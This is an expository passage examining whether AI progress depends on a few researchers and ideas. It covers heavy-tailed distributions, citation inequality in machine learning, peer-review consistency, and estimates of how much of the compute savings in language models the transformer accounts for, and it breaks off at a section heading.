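# How much AI progress depends on a few researchers and a few ideas

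## What "heavy-tailed contributions" means

Research contributions in artificial intelligence (AI) are heavy-tailed if a small share of the researchers, or of their ideas, accounts for a large share of the progress. How heavy-tailed they are affects how fast AI will improve as more people and money enter the field, and how much it is worth to a company to keep a particular person. Researchers studied this kind of concentration before AI was a field. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the contributions of chemists and physicists and found that most people had made one and a few had made a great many.

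Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the program does well on examples. For a language model, the first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model or run an experiment. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication.

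Two network designs often come up in arguments about credit. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997. It processes a text one word at a time and carries a running memory forward. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. It compares all the words of a passage with one another at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Nearly all leading language models since then have used some version of it. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier laboratories.

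Some people think AI advances through a few decisive people and ideas, and they usually cite the transformer as an example. In their view, most papers published each year make no noticeable difference to people who build models. Others think the transformer itself rested on years of earlier work, and that most of the gain comes from many people making small improvements to data, code and hardware. Part of the disagreement is over the term "heavy-tailed", which has a fairly exact meaning in statistics and several loose ones elsewhere.

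### Bell curves and heavy tails

Human height is the standard example of a quantity without a heavy tail. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of less than five. Town populations do have a heavy tail. At the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52, a ratio of about 150,000.

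In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few very large values make up a substantial share of the total. Heights, however, follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, in which values cluster around an average and extreme ones are so rare that they hardly affect the total. The tallest 1% of men account for only about 1.1% of men's combined height. In the QuantEcon teaching text *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, a million random draws from a bell curve include none as far as five standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the average.

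The share of output produced by the top performers varies widely, even among heavy-tailed jobs. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people*, reviewed research on many occupations and found that in jobs with bell-curve performance, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% account for 3 to 3.7% of output. In heavy-tailed jobs, they account for 4% to more than 80%. A mildly heavy tail is therefore hard to tell from a bell curve, while the top 1%'s share can differ twentyfold between two heavy-tailed jobs. Calling AI research heavy-tailed is not very informative without an estimate of how heavy the tail is.

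The Pareto distribution, or power law, puts a number on it. If *m* is the smallest value, the fraction of cases above any value *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where α (alpha) is the tail exponent. At α = 2, a threshold ten times higher leaves a hundredth as many cases above it. The share of the total that the top fraction *p* holds is then

$$S(p) = p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

The formula follows from the threshold for the top fraction *p*, which is $m\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. In a Pareto distribution, the average of everything above a threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and the average of the whole population is α/(α − 1) times *m*. Members of the top fraction therefore average $p^{-1/\alpha}$ times the population average. Since they make up a fraction *p* of the population, their share of the total is $p \cdot p^{-1/\alpha} = p^{1-1/\alpha}$.

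At α = 1.5 the top 1% hold 0.01 to the power of one third, about 22% of the total. At α = 2 they hold 10%, and at α = 3 a little under 5%. A smaller α means more concentration, and at α = 1 or below the formula breaks down because the distribution has no finite average. Any real sample still has an average, but the figure lurches from one sample to the next, depending on the largest value that happened to turn up. (Newman's exponents describe the number of cases at a value instead of above it, which makes them larger by one for the same data. The two conventions cause a good deal of confusion.)

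### Skills that multiply

In 1957, the physicist William Shockley offered an explanation of why scientists' output might be so uneven. He collected figures on papers and patents at Bell Laboratories and other research institutions, and found that the most productive individuals had up to a hundred times the output of the least productive, as *The fair reward problem* (2019) recounts. He treated publishing a paper as a series of hurdles. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* lists eight: a researcher has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, benefit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist through the changes a journal demands.

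A researcher who fails at any one of these has no paper, so Shockley multiplied the chances of succeeding at each instead of adding them. Someone 1.5 times as good as average at all eight would be about 26 times as productive (1.5⁸), without seeming extraordinary at any single one. If the factors were added, the same person would be only 1.5 times as productive. If that person were a tenth as good as average at just one of the eight, their productivity would fall from 26 times the average to 1.7 times.

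Logarithms turn products into sums, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. So when many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve, and the result itself follows a lognormal distribution, as Shockley's data did.

Cumulative advantage is another possible explanation for the heavy tail. Early success brings money and attention, which bring more success, and this can produce much the same curve as the hurdle model without large differences in skill. Several readers of the account of Shockley's eight hurdles raised this objection. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis address the same problem in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, which studies fighter aces, Olympic athletes, and biology and computer science faculty who compete for grants. In each case, a heavy tail can come from runaway dominance or from skill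 that accumulates under fair conditions. The hurdle model also describes people who clear every hurdle alone. In a team, someone who cannot write can work with someone who can, and it is not obvious whether this narrows the gaps between people or widens them by letting the strongest draw on everyone else's labour.

Statisticians also struggle to tell a lognormal from a power law. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) lists this difficulty first among its findings and adds that the lognormal usually seems to fit better. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) found that the lognormal fit much better for a group of highly productive researchers. About half of the artificial samples the study generated from the fitted lognormal deviated from the curve more than the real data did, as expected when the fit is good.

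The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto distribution makes little difference to the top 1%'s share of the total. That share is about 9% for a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, and 10% for a Pareto with α = 2. But the top 0.01% has 1% of the total under the Pareto and about 0.3% under the lognormal. Claims about the handful of best researchers in the world depend on this part of the distribution, where there is the least data.

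The two oldest rules about scientists' output have that problem. Lotka's law, as *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) summarizes it, holds that the number of people who make *n* contributions is about 1/*n*² of the number who make one, so about 60% of contributors make only one. Price's law, which Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963 and *Predicting publication productivity for researchers* (2019) restates, holds that half of a field's publications come from the square root of the number of its researchers. Ten people would produce half the publications in a field of 100, and 100 people would produce half in a field of 10,000, so concentration would rise as a field grew. Later counts have mostly not matched Price's figure.

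Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, found that Lotka had cut off the chemists' curve at 30 entries, although the biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. The cut removed about 17% of all the chemists' entries. This omission matters because an inverse-square law corresponds to α = 1, where the total depends heavily on the largest values. Lotka had reason to be wary of totals like Abderhalden's, because the count credited only the senior author of a joint paper and 346 papers were unlikely to be one person's work. The same doubt applies to crediting a frontier model to the famous names attached to it.

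### Four claims in one phrase

People who call AI research heavy-tailed may mean that outcomes are unequal, that abilities are unequal, that a few ideas matter most, or that particular people are irreplaceable. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Luck alone can produce unequal outcomes among people of equal ability. Suppose 1,024 equally able researchers each start with a standing of 1 (a measure of citations, funding and offers from good collaborators) and carry out ten projects. Each project has an even chance of doubling the researcher's standing and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On average, one researcher will succeed ten times and end at 1,024, ten will succeed nine times and end at 512, and the median researcher will end at 32. The top eleven, about 1% of the group, will hold about 10% of the total standing, roughly the same share as in a Pareto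 distribution with α = 2. A company that hired them for their talent would have wasted its money, since their next projects would be no more likely to succeed than anyone else's.

Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) built a more elaborate simulation on this principle in *Talent vs Luck*. Talent in it follows a bell curve. According to *Exploring the role of talent and luck in getting success* (2018), all the simulated people start with the same capital, and the more talented they are, the more likely they are to double it after a lucky event. Success followed a power law, and the most talented people almost never finished at the top. This result depends partly on the settings. Talent averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so someone two standard deviations above average is only a third more likely than the average person to profit from a lucky event. The simulation shows only that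 luck could produce the pattern.

Success in science does not look like pure chance, because earlier performance helps predict it. Daniel and Todd report that past citations predict future citations and prizes in a range of disciplines, and that scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later success in mathematics. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, tried to measure how much scientists differ in productivity. They asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties, and used the answers to infer how productive each professor expected to be. Within similar fields, they estimated that the professor at the 90th percentile was about 30 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Differences in productivity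 accounted for 46% of the variance in output.

Those figures are based on hypothetical choices and reflect what professors believe about themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as upper bounds. They also cannot separate a professor's own ability from advantages accumulated over a career. Still, together with the prediction results, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is equally good and the most successful were just lucky. The spread in ability is probably large, but smaller than the spread in results.

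Whether a few ideas matter most is also a separate question, because ideas can be unequal even when researchers are not. A researcher no better than the rest may have an idea worth a thousand others.

Irreplaceability depends on a person's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that halves the cost of training, and another group was three months from publishing the same thing. The researcher would usually get credit for the whole saving for as long as anyone uses the method, but the counterfactual contribution is only three months of that saving. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review argued that if the best scientist will get a thousand more citations than the second best, a funder should not conclude that the best is worth a thousand times more money, because the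 runner-up's work may be nearly as good. Someone who gets little credit can also be hard to replace, such as an engineer with no publications who may be the only person who knows why a particular training run keeps failing.

The average contribution is total output divided by the number of researchers, and the marginal contribution is what the next researcher adds. If a hundred researchers produce 1,000 units of progress and the hundred-and-first raises the total to 1,004, the average is about 10 and the marginal contribution is 4, perhaps because the easy problems have been solved or because the newcomer has to share the same compute. Hiring decisions depend on the marginal contribution, while claims about how talented a laboratory is usually rest on the average or on its best researcher.

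### What each view predicts

If AI progress depends mostly on a few people and ideas, we should expect one or two innovations to account for most of the measured fall in the compute needed for a given result. The transformer is the leading candidate. We should also expect rivals to need years to rediscover what a leading lab has found, the lab to struggle if a key person leaves, and a few researchers to be paid far more than the rest. Adding a hundred ordinary researchers should do little, except by raising the chance that one of them turns out to be extraordinary.

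If AI progress comes from broad incremental effort, we should expect many modest gains, and several groups should reach the same result within months of each other. Researchers' departures should have little effect on a lab's output. Adding researchers, or giving existing ones more compute, should bring steady though probably diminishing returns.

Progress could depend on a few ideas without depending on a few researchers, or the reverse. The decisive ideas might be few but within reach of dozens of competent groups. In that case, the LSTM and the transformer would deserve their fame, but their inventors would have been replaceable. Or the ideas might be many and small, while only a few hundred people knew how to make them work together. Progress would then depend heavily on those people, even though none of them had discovered anything famous.

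## How unequal citations are, and what they measure

People who want to know whether a few papers account for most AI progress usually start with citations. Researchers list the earlier work they used, and databases such as Google Scholar, Web of Science and OpenAlex count these references. In machine learning, the part of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, a few papers have very large citation counts. It is much less clear how well those counts measure contribution.

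### The papers at the top

In April 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the 25 most-cited papers published since 2000, using the median across five databases. A 2016 paper by four researchers at Microsoft Research Asia ranked first, as Bela reported in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*. It introduced residual networks, or ResNets. Neural networks with many layers used to perform worse because the learning signal faded as it passed through them. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its input to its output, which gives the signal a shortcut. The paper had between 103,756 and 254,074 citations, depending on the database, so its count is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4.

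The transformer paper, "Attention is all you need", came seventh, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the current wave of research on many-layered networks (deep learning), came eighth. A 2015 review article called "Deep learning", by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, came sixteenth.

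*Science's golden oldies* (Van Noorden, 2025) ranks the works cited most often by papers published in 2023. ResNet was again first and the transformer third. The LSTM paper, by then 26 years old, was tenth, although its citation count for that year ranged from 2,394 in one database to 12,355 in another.

In November 2025 Bengio became the first person with more than a million citations on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*. Most of a famous researcher's citations usually come from a few papers. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, found that LeCun had 658 papers with at least one citation. The most cited 1% of these, six or seven papers, received 54% of his citations, while the bottom half received 0.9%. Among 15 Nobel laureates, the most cited 1% of each person's papers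 received 30% of their citations on average.

### Machine learning compared with other fields

We can learn little about AI in particular from these figures, because citations are very uneven in every field. The economist Robin Hanson has used this to argue against the idea that AI progress will be "lumpy", meaning that it will come in a few big jumps. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he called citations one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness available. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated. Hanson thought citations were equally lumpy across fields and over time, but not very lumpy, since the most-cited papers hold a relatively small share of all citations.

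The main evidence that citations are distributed similarly across fields comes from *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), which studied 14 fields and divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper in developmental biology was about 50 times as likely as one in aerospace engineering to have 100 citations, but after the division the distributions for all 14 fields nearly coincided. A single lognormal with a log variance of 1.3 fitted them all. The fields included cybernetics, a branch of computer science, where the log variance for the 704 papers from 1999 was also 1.3.

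For a lognormal, the share of the total that the top fraction *p* holds is

$$S(p) = \Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, *z* is the number of standard deviations above average at which the top fraction begins, and Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With σ² = 1.3, the top 1% of papers hold about 12% of citations and the top 10% hold about 44%. Hanson's description fits the top 1% fairly well, but 44% is not a small share.

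The match between fields is also looser than it first appeared. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan repeated the exercise with 184 fields in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (2011). If all fields had the same curve, about 10% of each field's papers should belong to the top 10% overall. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the science of paper and wood. It fell outside 9% to 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 fields expected by chance. Much of the gap came from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. Without those papers, 23 of 176 fields fell outside that range, compared with an expected 14.

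*Science of science* (2022) describes how Radicchi and Castellano later restored the match with a different adjustment. They divided citations by one number and then raised the result to a power, estimating both from the data. Raising a lognormal to a power changes its σ, so two fields can match after the adjustment even if citations are much more concentrated in one of them, and the match therefore doesn't support Hanson's case. The σ before any such adjustment is more relevant. According to *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation* (2020), it was between 1 and 1.2 for various journals, fields and institutions, which puts the top 1%'s share between 9% and 13%. That range is narrow, so on this evidence Hanson was roughly right about science before deep learning.

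Citations may not be able to settle the question. Hanson conceded in the interview that lumpiness might vary by field "in some more fundamental sense" and still look the same in citations. A paper that cites the transformer and a minor dataset gives each one citation, however much more it owes to the transformer. Reference lists have similar lengths and conventions in every field, so citations could be distributed similarly even in fields where the value of discoveries is distributed quite differently. Hanson's comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is no lumpier than other progress.

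### Narrowing after the transformer

Hanson's claim that citation lumpiness is constant over time has held up less well. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, they calculated the Gini coefficient of citations across all the papers cited that year. This measure of inequality is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper receives them all. It was about 0.60 until 2017, when the transformer appeared, then rose to a peak of 0.69 and fell slightly.

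If yearly citations were lognormal, the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.60 to 0.69 (σ from about 1.19 to about 1.44) would mean that the share of citations going to the top 1% of cited papers rose from about 13% to about 19%, and the share going to the top 10% from 46% to 56%. That is a substantial change, but it is far from a handful of papers receiving nearly all citations. The figures leave out papers that nobody cited in a given year, so inequality among all papers is higher. Because the database's citation records are incomplete before 2012, the flat stretch before the rise covers only about five years.

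Lu and colleagues argue more broadly that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one will need. They took the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unevenly papers were spread over them. The Gini for keywords was flat from 1990 to 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33. They also treated each noun as an idea. A noun counted as active once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without doing so. After AlexNet, and again after the transformer, the number of active ideas grew along an S-shaped curve towards a higher ceiling and then fell below it. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer.

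There are several reasons for caution. Lu and colleagues' data cover only two complete cycles, and they call the period since 2022 too short for definite claims about large language models. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, which alone would make AI keywords more common across computer science, even if AI researchers had not narrowed their interests. Nouns are also a rough measure of ideas. Lu and colleagues got similar results with other software and with phrases instead of single nouns, but a word can still disappear because people renamed what it stood for.

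Attention might also have narrowed for reasons other than breakthroughs. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the field's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to benchmarking, the practice of judging research by its scores on shared tests. If they are right, the field would have converged on whatever design scored best, which happened to be the transformer. Either way, the narrowing has not obviously slowed AI down so far. Lu and colleagues accept that converging on a method that works can be efficient, but they worry about what will be left when that method stops producing progress, which nobody can check yet.

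### The most-cited authors

Citations can also be used to rank people. For *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal looked for the leading AI researchers at US institutions between 2010 and 2021. They listed the 100 people with the most AI papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (the largest number *h* such that a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each). All three measures dropped steeply after about the 25th person.

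The three lists of 100 contained 217 different people. There would have been 100 if the lists were identical and 300 if they had no one in common, so who counts as a leading researcher depends a good deal on the measure. Of the 100 most-cited people, 61 worked in industry, more than on the other two lists combined.

Some authors rank at the top for odd reasons. The highest-ranked author averaged 75 papers a year, which raises the same doubt as the chemist Abderhalden's 346 entries in Lotka's data. CSET also found a handful of people who became "top-cited" almost by accident. A graduate student who helps early on with an industry paper that later receives tens of thousands of citations can enter the list with only a few publications.

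About 62% of the 217 worked at ten universities and companies, including 38 at Google. Perhaps the best researchers go to these places, or perhaps the places make their researchers look better by providing money, computers, students and a well-known name. CSET lists these possibilities without choosing between them, but it cites an analysis of US medical research grants in which less prestigious institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar than prestigious ones. That is some reason to doubt that prestige reflects only ability, although medical research is very different from training neural networks.

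### Whether reviewers and citations agree

One way to test whether citations track quality is to compare them with experts' opinions of the same papers. A 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, made this comparison possible. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

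Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up the papers' citations. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few very high counts would not dominate the results. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and later citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. Many of these had appeared elsewhere, and the most-cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

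Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers could recognise poor papers but not good ones. They found a correlation between scores and citations of 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted ones. Part of that gap arises because accepted papers all have high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables covers a narrow range. If the correlation across all submissions were 0.3 and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers probably did have particular trouble judging the accepted papers, though less than the gap between 0.22 and 0.05 suggests. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, read the 2014 data more favourably, as evidence that scores correlate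 moderately well with citations.

Reviewers' answers to other questions predicted citations slightly better. Among accepted papers, their answers about whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. The best predictor, at 0.25, was how confident reviewers were in their own reviews. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers were more confident when a paper was clearly written, and that clear papers attract more citations. If so, citations partly measure good writing.

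This doesn't show that citations are meaningless, because review scores are a poor standard for judging anything. After correcting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the variation in a typical reviewer's score came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. But the experiment does make it hard to believe that experts could foresee a paper's eventual fame when they first read it.

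### Why credit and contribution come apart

Recognition tends to go to those who already have it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "Matthew effect" after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. This form of cumulative advantage affects citations partly because researchers find papers through other papers' reference lists, so they are more likely to see papers that many people have cited.

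Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current total. After many citations, every possible split between the two is equally likely. Half the time, one paper will have at least three times as many citations as the other, and a fifth of the time at least nine times as many. The split settles early, so in hindsight it looks like a stable difference in quality.

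Methods and software also collect citations in a way that discoveries do not. Van Noorden's top ten for 2023 includes a formula for analysing genetic tests, a guide to interpreting interviews, a checklist for writing reviews, and two papers on calculating the behaviour of electrons. The paper on DESeq2, a program for analysing gene activity, is the 18th most cited of those published this century, according to EMBL's *The usefulness of tools*. Kieron Burke, who co-wrote the most-cited electron paper on the list, doubts that many people who cite it have read it. Researchers in that field have to specify which of several competing approximations they used, and they do so by citing the paper.

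Much of machine learning consists of methods, and researchers routinely cite the methods they use, which adds to the citation counts of the field's most famous papers. Someone who uses a ResNet to sort medical images, for example, will cite the 2016 ResNet paper. The citation is evidence of use, and usefulness is a real contribution, but it doesn't measure how much better the ResNet was than the next best option.

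People can also stop citing a paper while they still use its ideas. Lu and colleagues found that the transformer paper's share of yearly citations peaked and then declined, as AlexNet's had, although the design was still widely used. Once everyone knows an idea, authors cite a more recent model that contains it, or cite nothing.

Credit also tends to go to the latest paper in a line of work. Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of the LSTM, told Van Noorden that some of the most famous AI papers failed to cite the original work, published when computing was millions of times more expensive. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the matter, but the pattern does not depend on anyone behaving badly. The 2015 review "Deep learning" is sixteenth in *Nature*'s ranking because authors find it convenient to cite one summary instead of the dozens of papers it summarises. This habit would raise the review's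 score on the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors.

Unpublished work receives no citations, so citation counts miss the people who develop methods that frontier laboratories keep secret. Laboratories now do this with many of their methods. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. CSET's list stops in 2021, when companies still published much of their important work, and a similar list for the years since would probably miss more of the people who matter. It would also be less reliable because recent AI papers have had only about three years to collect citations. Waltman and colleagues found that differences between fields grew much larger when they counted citations over three years instead of ten.

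### Ability and luck across a career

A single paper's citations depend heavily on fashion and chance, but a whole career might still reveal something about the scientist. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues, 2016) used the publication records of physicists and scientists in several other fields to study when in a career the most-cited paper appears. It was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, whereas it should come late if scientists improved with experience and early if they declined. Scientists often have their biggest success fairly early only because they publish more papers in those years.

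To explain this, Sinatra and colleagues proposed that the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years is a product:

$$c_{10} = Q_i \times p$$

Here *p* is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* belongs to scientist *i*. Given the same *p*, a scientist with a higher *Q* produces a better-cited paper. Because *Q* stays roughly constant throughout a career and *p* is random, a scientist's best paper can come at any time. This model fitted the data better than one in which scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote.

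How much a single paper reveals about its author depends on how much *Q* varies relative to *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of *p* has a standard deviation of 1 and the logarithm of *Q* has a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck then accounts for 80% of the variance between single papers (1 out of 1.25, on the logarithmic scale). Over forty papers, most of the luck averages out, and *Q* accounts for about 91% of the variance between people's averages.

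A scientist who works on many projects is also more likely to produce a famous paper than an equally good scientist who works on few. Under the same assumptions, the best of a hundred papers typically has about two and a half times as many citations as the best of ten.

*Q* surely reflects some ability, but it is estimated from citations, so it also includes anything else that raises a person's citations year after year, such as a well-known laboratory, strong collaborators or a famous name. The model also credits a paper to each of its authors, which is a problem in a field where papers can have dozens. And it may underestimate how unevenly citations are spread across the papers of top researchers. If *p* had the same distribution for everyone, with the spread assumed above, the Gini within each career would be about 0.52. Frahm and Shepelyansky found 0.59 for Frahm and 0.91 for LeCun. They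 counted all citations to papers of any age, which exaggerates the difference, and they mostly chose people who were famous because of a huge success. Even so, such a large gap suggests that successful papers attract more citations because they are already highly cited, which a single draw of luck does not capture.

Under this model, a laboratory has little reason to pay a researcher much more for one famous paper. With the spreads assumed above, someone whose only paper received twenty times the typical number of citations would have an expected *Q* only about 1.8 times the typical value. Someone who averaged twenty times the typical number over forty papers would have an expected *Q* about fifteen times the typical value.

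## How much measured progress comes from a few innovations

Citation counts show which papers people use, but not how much the ideas in them improved AI. For language models, researchers can measure improvement more directly by working out how much compute each method saves, then checking whether a few methods account for most of the savings.

### Measuring an idea in compute

A language model's pretraining loss measures how wrong its guesses about the next word are, so lower is better. More compute lowers the loss, and a better method reaches the same loss with less compute. The factor by which a method cuts the compute is its compute-equivalent gain, so a method that halves the compute has a gain of 2x.

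A single number is enough only if the saving is the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute *C*, and the new one reaches it with compute *C*′, the gain is

$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C'}$$

If *f* is 2 at every value of *C*, the improvement is scale-independent. If *f* is 2 for a small model and 50 for a large one, the improvement is scale-dependent, and any figure for its size must specify a scale.

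Researchers usually measure a component's gain with an ablation. They take a model with all the modern components, replace one with its older equivalent, and train the model again. If it now needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the component's gain is 1.5x at that scale.

### An estimate of 22,000x

Ablations take a lot of compute, so the best-known estimate of total progress comes from published models instead. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, in which the loss depends on a model's size, the amount of training data and the year. The year stands for everything that newer models do better than older ones of the same size with the same data. The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about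 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023.

The 22,000x figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that their data do not directly show a gain of that size, or even one of 10,000x. They also warn that some innovations may help only at certain scales.

The transformer's gain, estimated separately, is 7.2x, with a range of 3.3x to 45.7x. Because gains multiply, it is natural to divide the total of 22,000x using logarithms. On these figures, the most famous idea in the field accounts for about 20% of the progress (ln 7.2 / ln 22,000), and the rest comes from things that are harder to name.

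### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the rest by training a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) and swapping out its components one at a time.

The largest gain, 1.87x, came from applying normalization before each block of calculation instead of after it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, gave 1.67x. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, gave 1.17x. Different schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

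The gains were even smaller in combination. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a total of 21.7x over the LSTM, but the measured total was 7.9x. For four changes made to the transformer after 2017, the predicted total was 3.55x and the measured total was 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a modern car's engine by replacing it with a Model T engine. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would overrate the modern engine. Combining the improvements that separate papers report therefore exaggerates the total.

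A University of Chicago team independently found much the same thing. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three widely used improvements together gave a 3.5x gain on a model with 165 million parameters.

Some improvements are hard to test on a small model, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other papers. They used 2x for the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each word. Better data added at most 3x, and better ways of cutting text into pieces added about 1.6x. These bring the total to about 76x, and 22,000x is about 290 times that.

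### Gains that grow with scale

Most of the missing gain may come from the transformer after all. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and plotted loss against compute. No model can predict text perfectly, so they subtracted a floor of 1.9 from each loss. What remained fell as a power of compute:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent here describes how fast the loss falls as compute grows, and is not the tail exponent of a power law. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute therefore has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. When the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow about 24-fold to keep up, so the transformer's compute advantage grows by a factor of 2.4.

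The gain was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77x at 2017 compute levels. The four later modifications to the transformer barely changed the slope, so their gain stays small at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised putting most of it into size. Under their rule, ten times more compute meant a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that the two should grow at about the same rate. The difference hardly matters for small models. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula that gives a gain from switching to the newer rule of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 3.7x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which they take as the typical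 budget of a notable model in 2023.

They then extended all the measured trends to that budget.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

The transformer's share is ln 352 / ln 3,360, or about 72%. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88% of the total. Most of the 2.6x in the third row comes from the 2x for mixture-of-experts.

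This account also explains why Ho and colleagues gave the transformer so much less credit. They modelled its advantage as a fixed percentage cut in the loss at every scale. If the advantage really grew with scale, their equation would have attributed the growth to the passing years, as if researchers had kept finding new methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives an example in which the field switches to transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger by 2025. The statistics would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm after the switch.

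Ho and colleagues considered whether the transformer had been pivotal and later ideas less important. They doubted it because progress did not slow after 2018 and, if anything, sped up slightly. But we should expect that if the transformer's gain grows with compute, since developers were building much larger models every year.

### How far to trust the result

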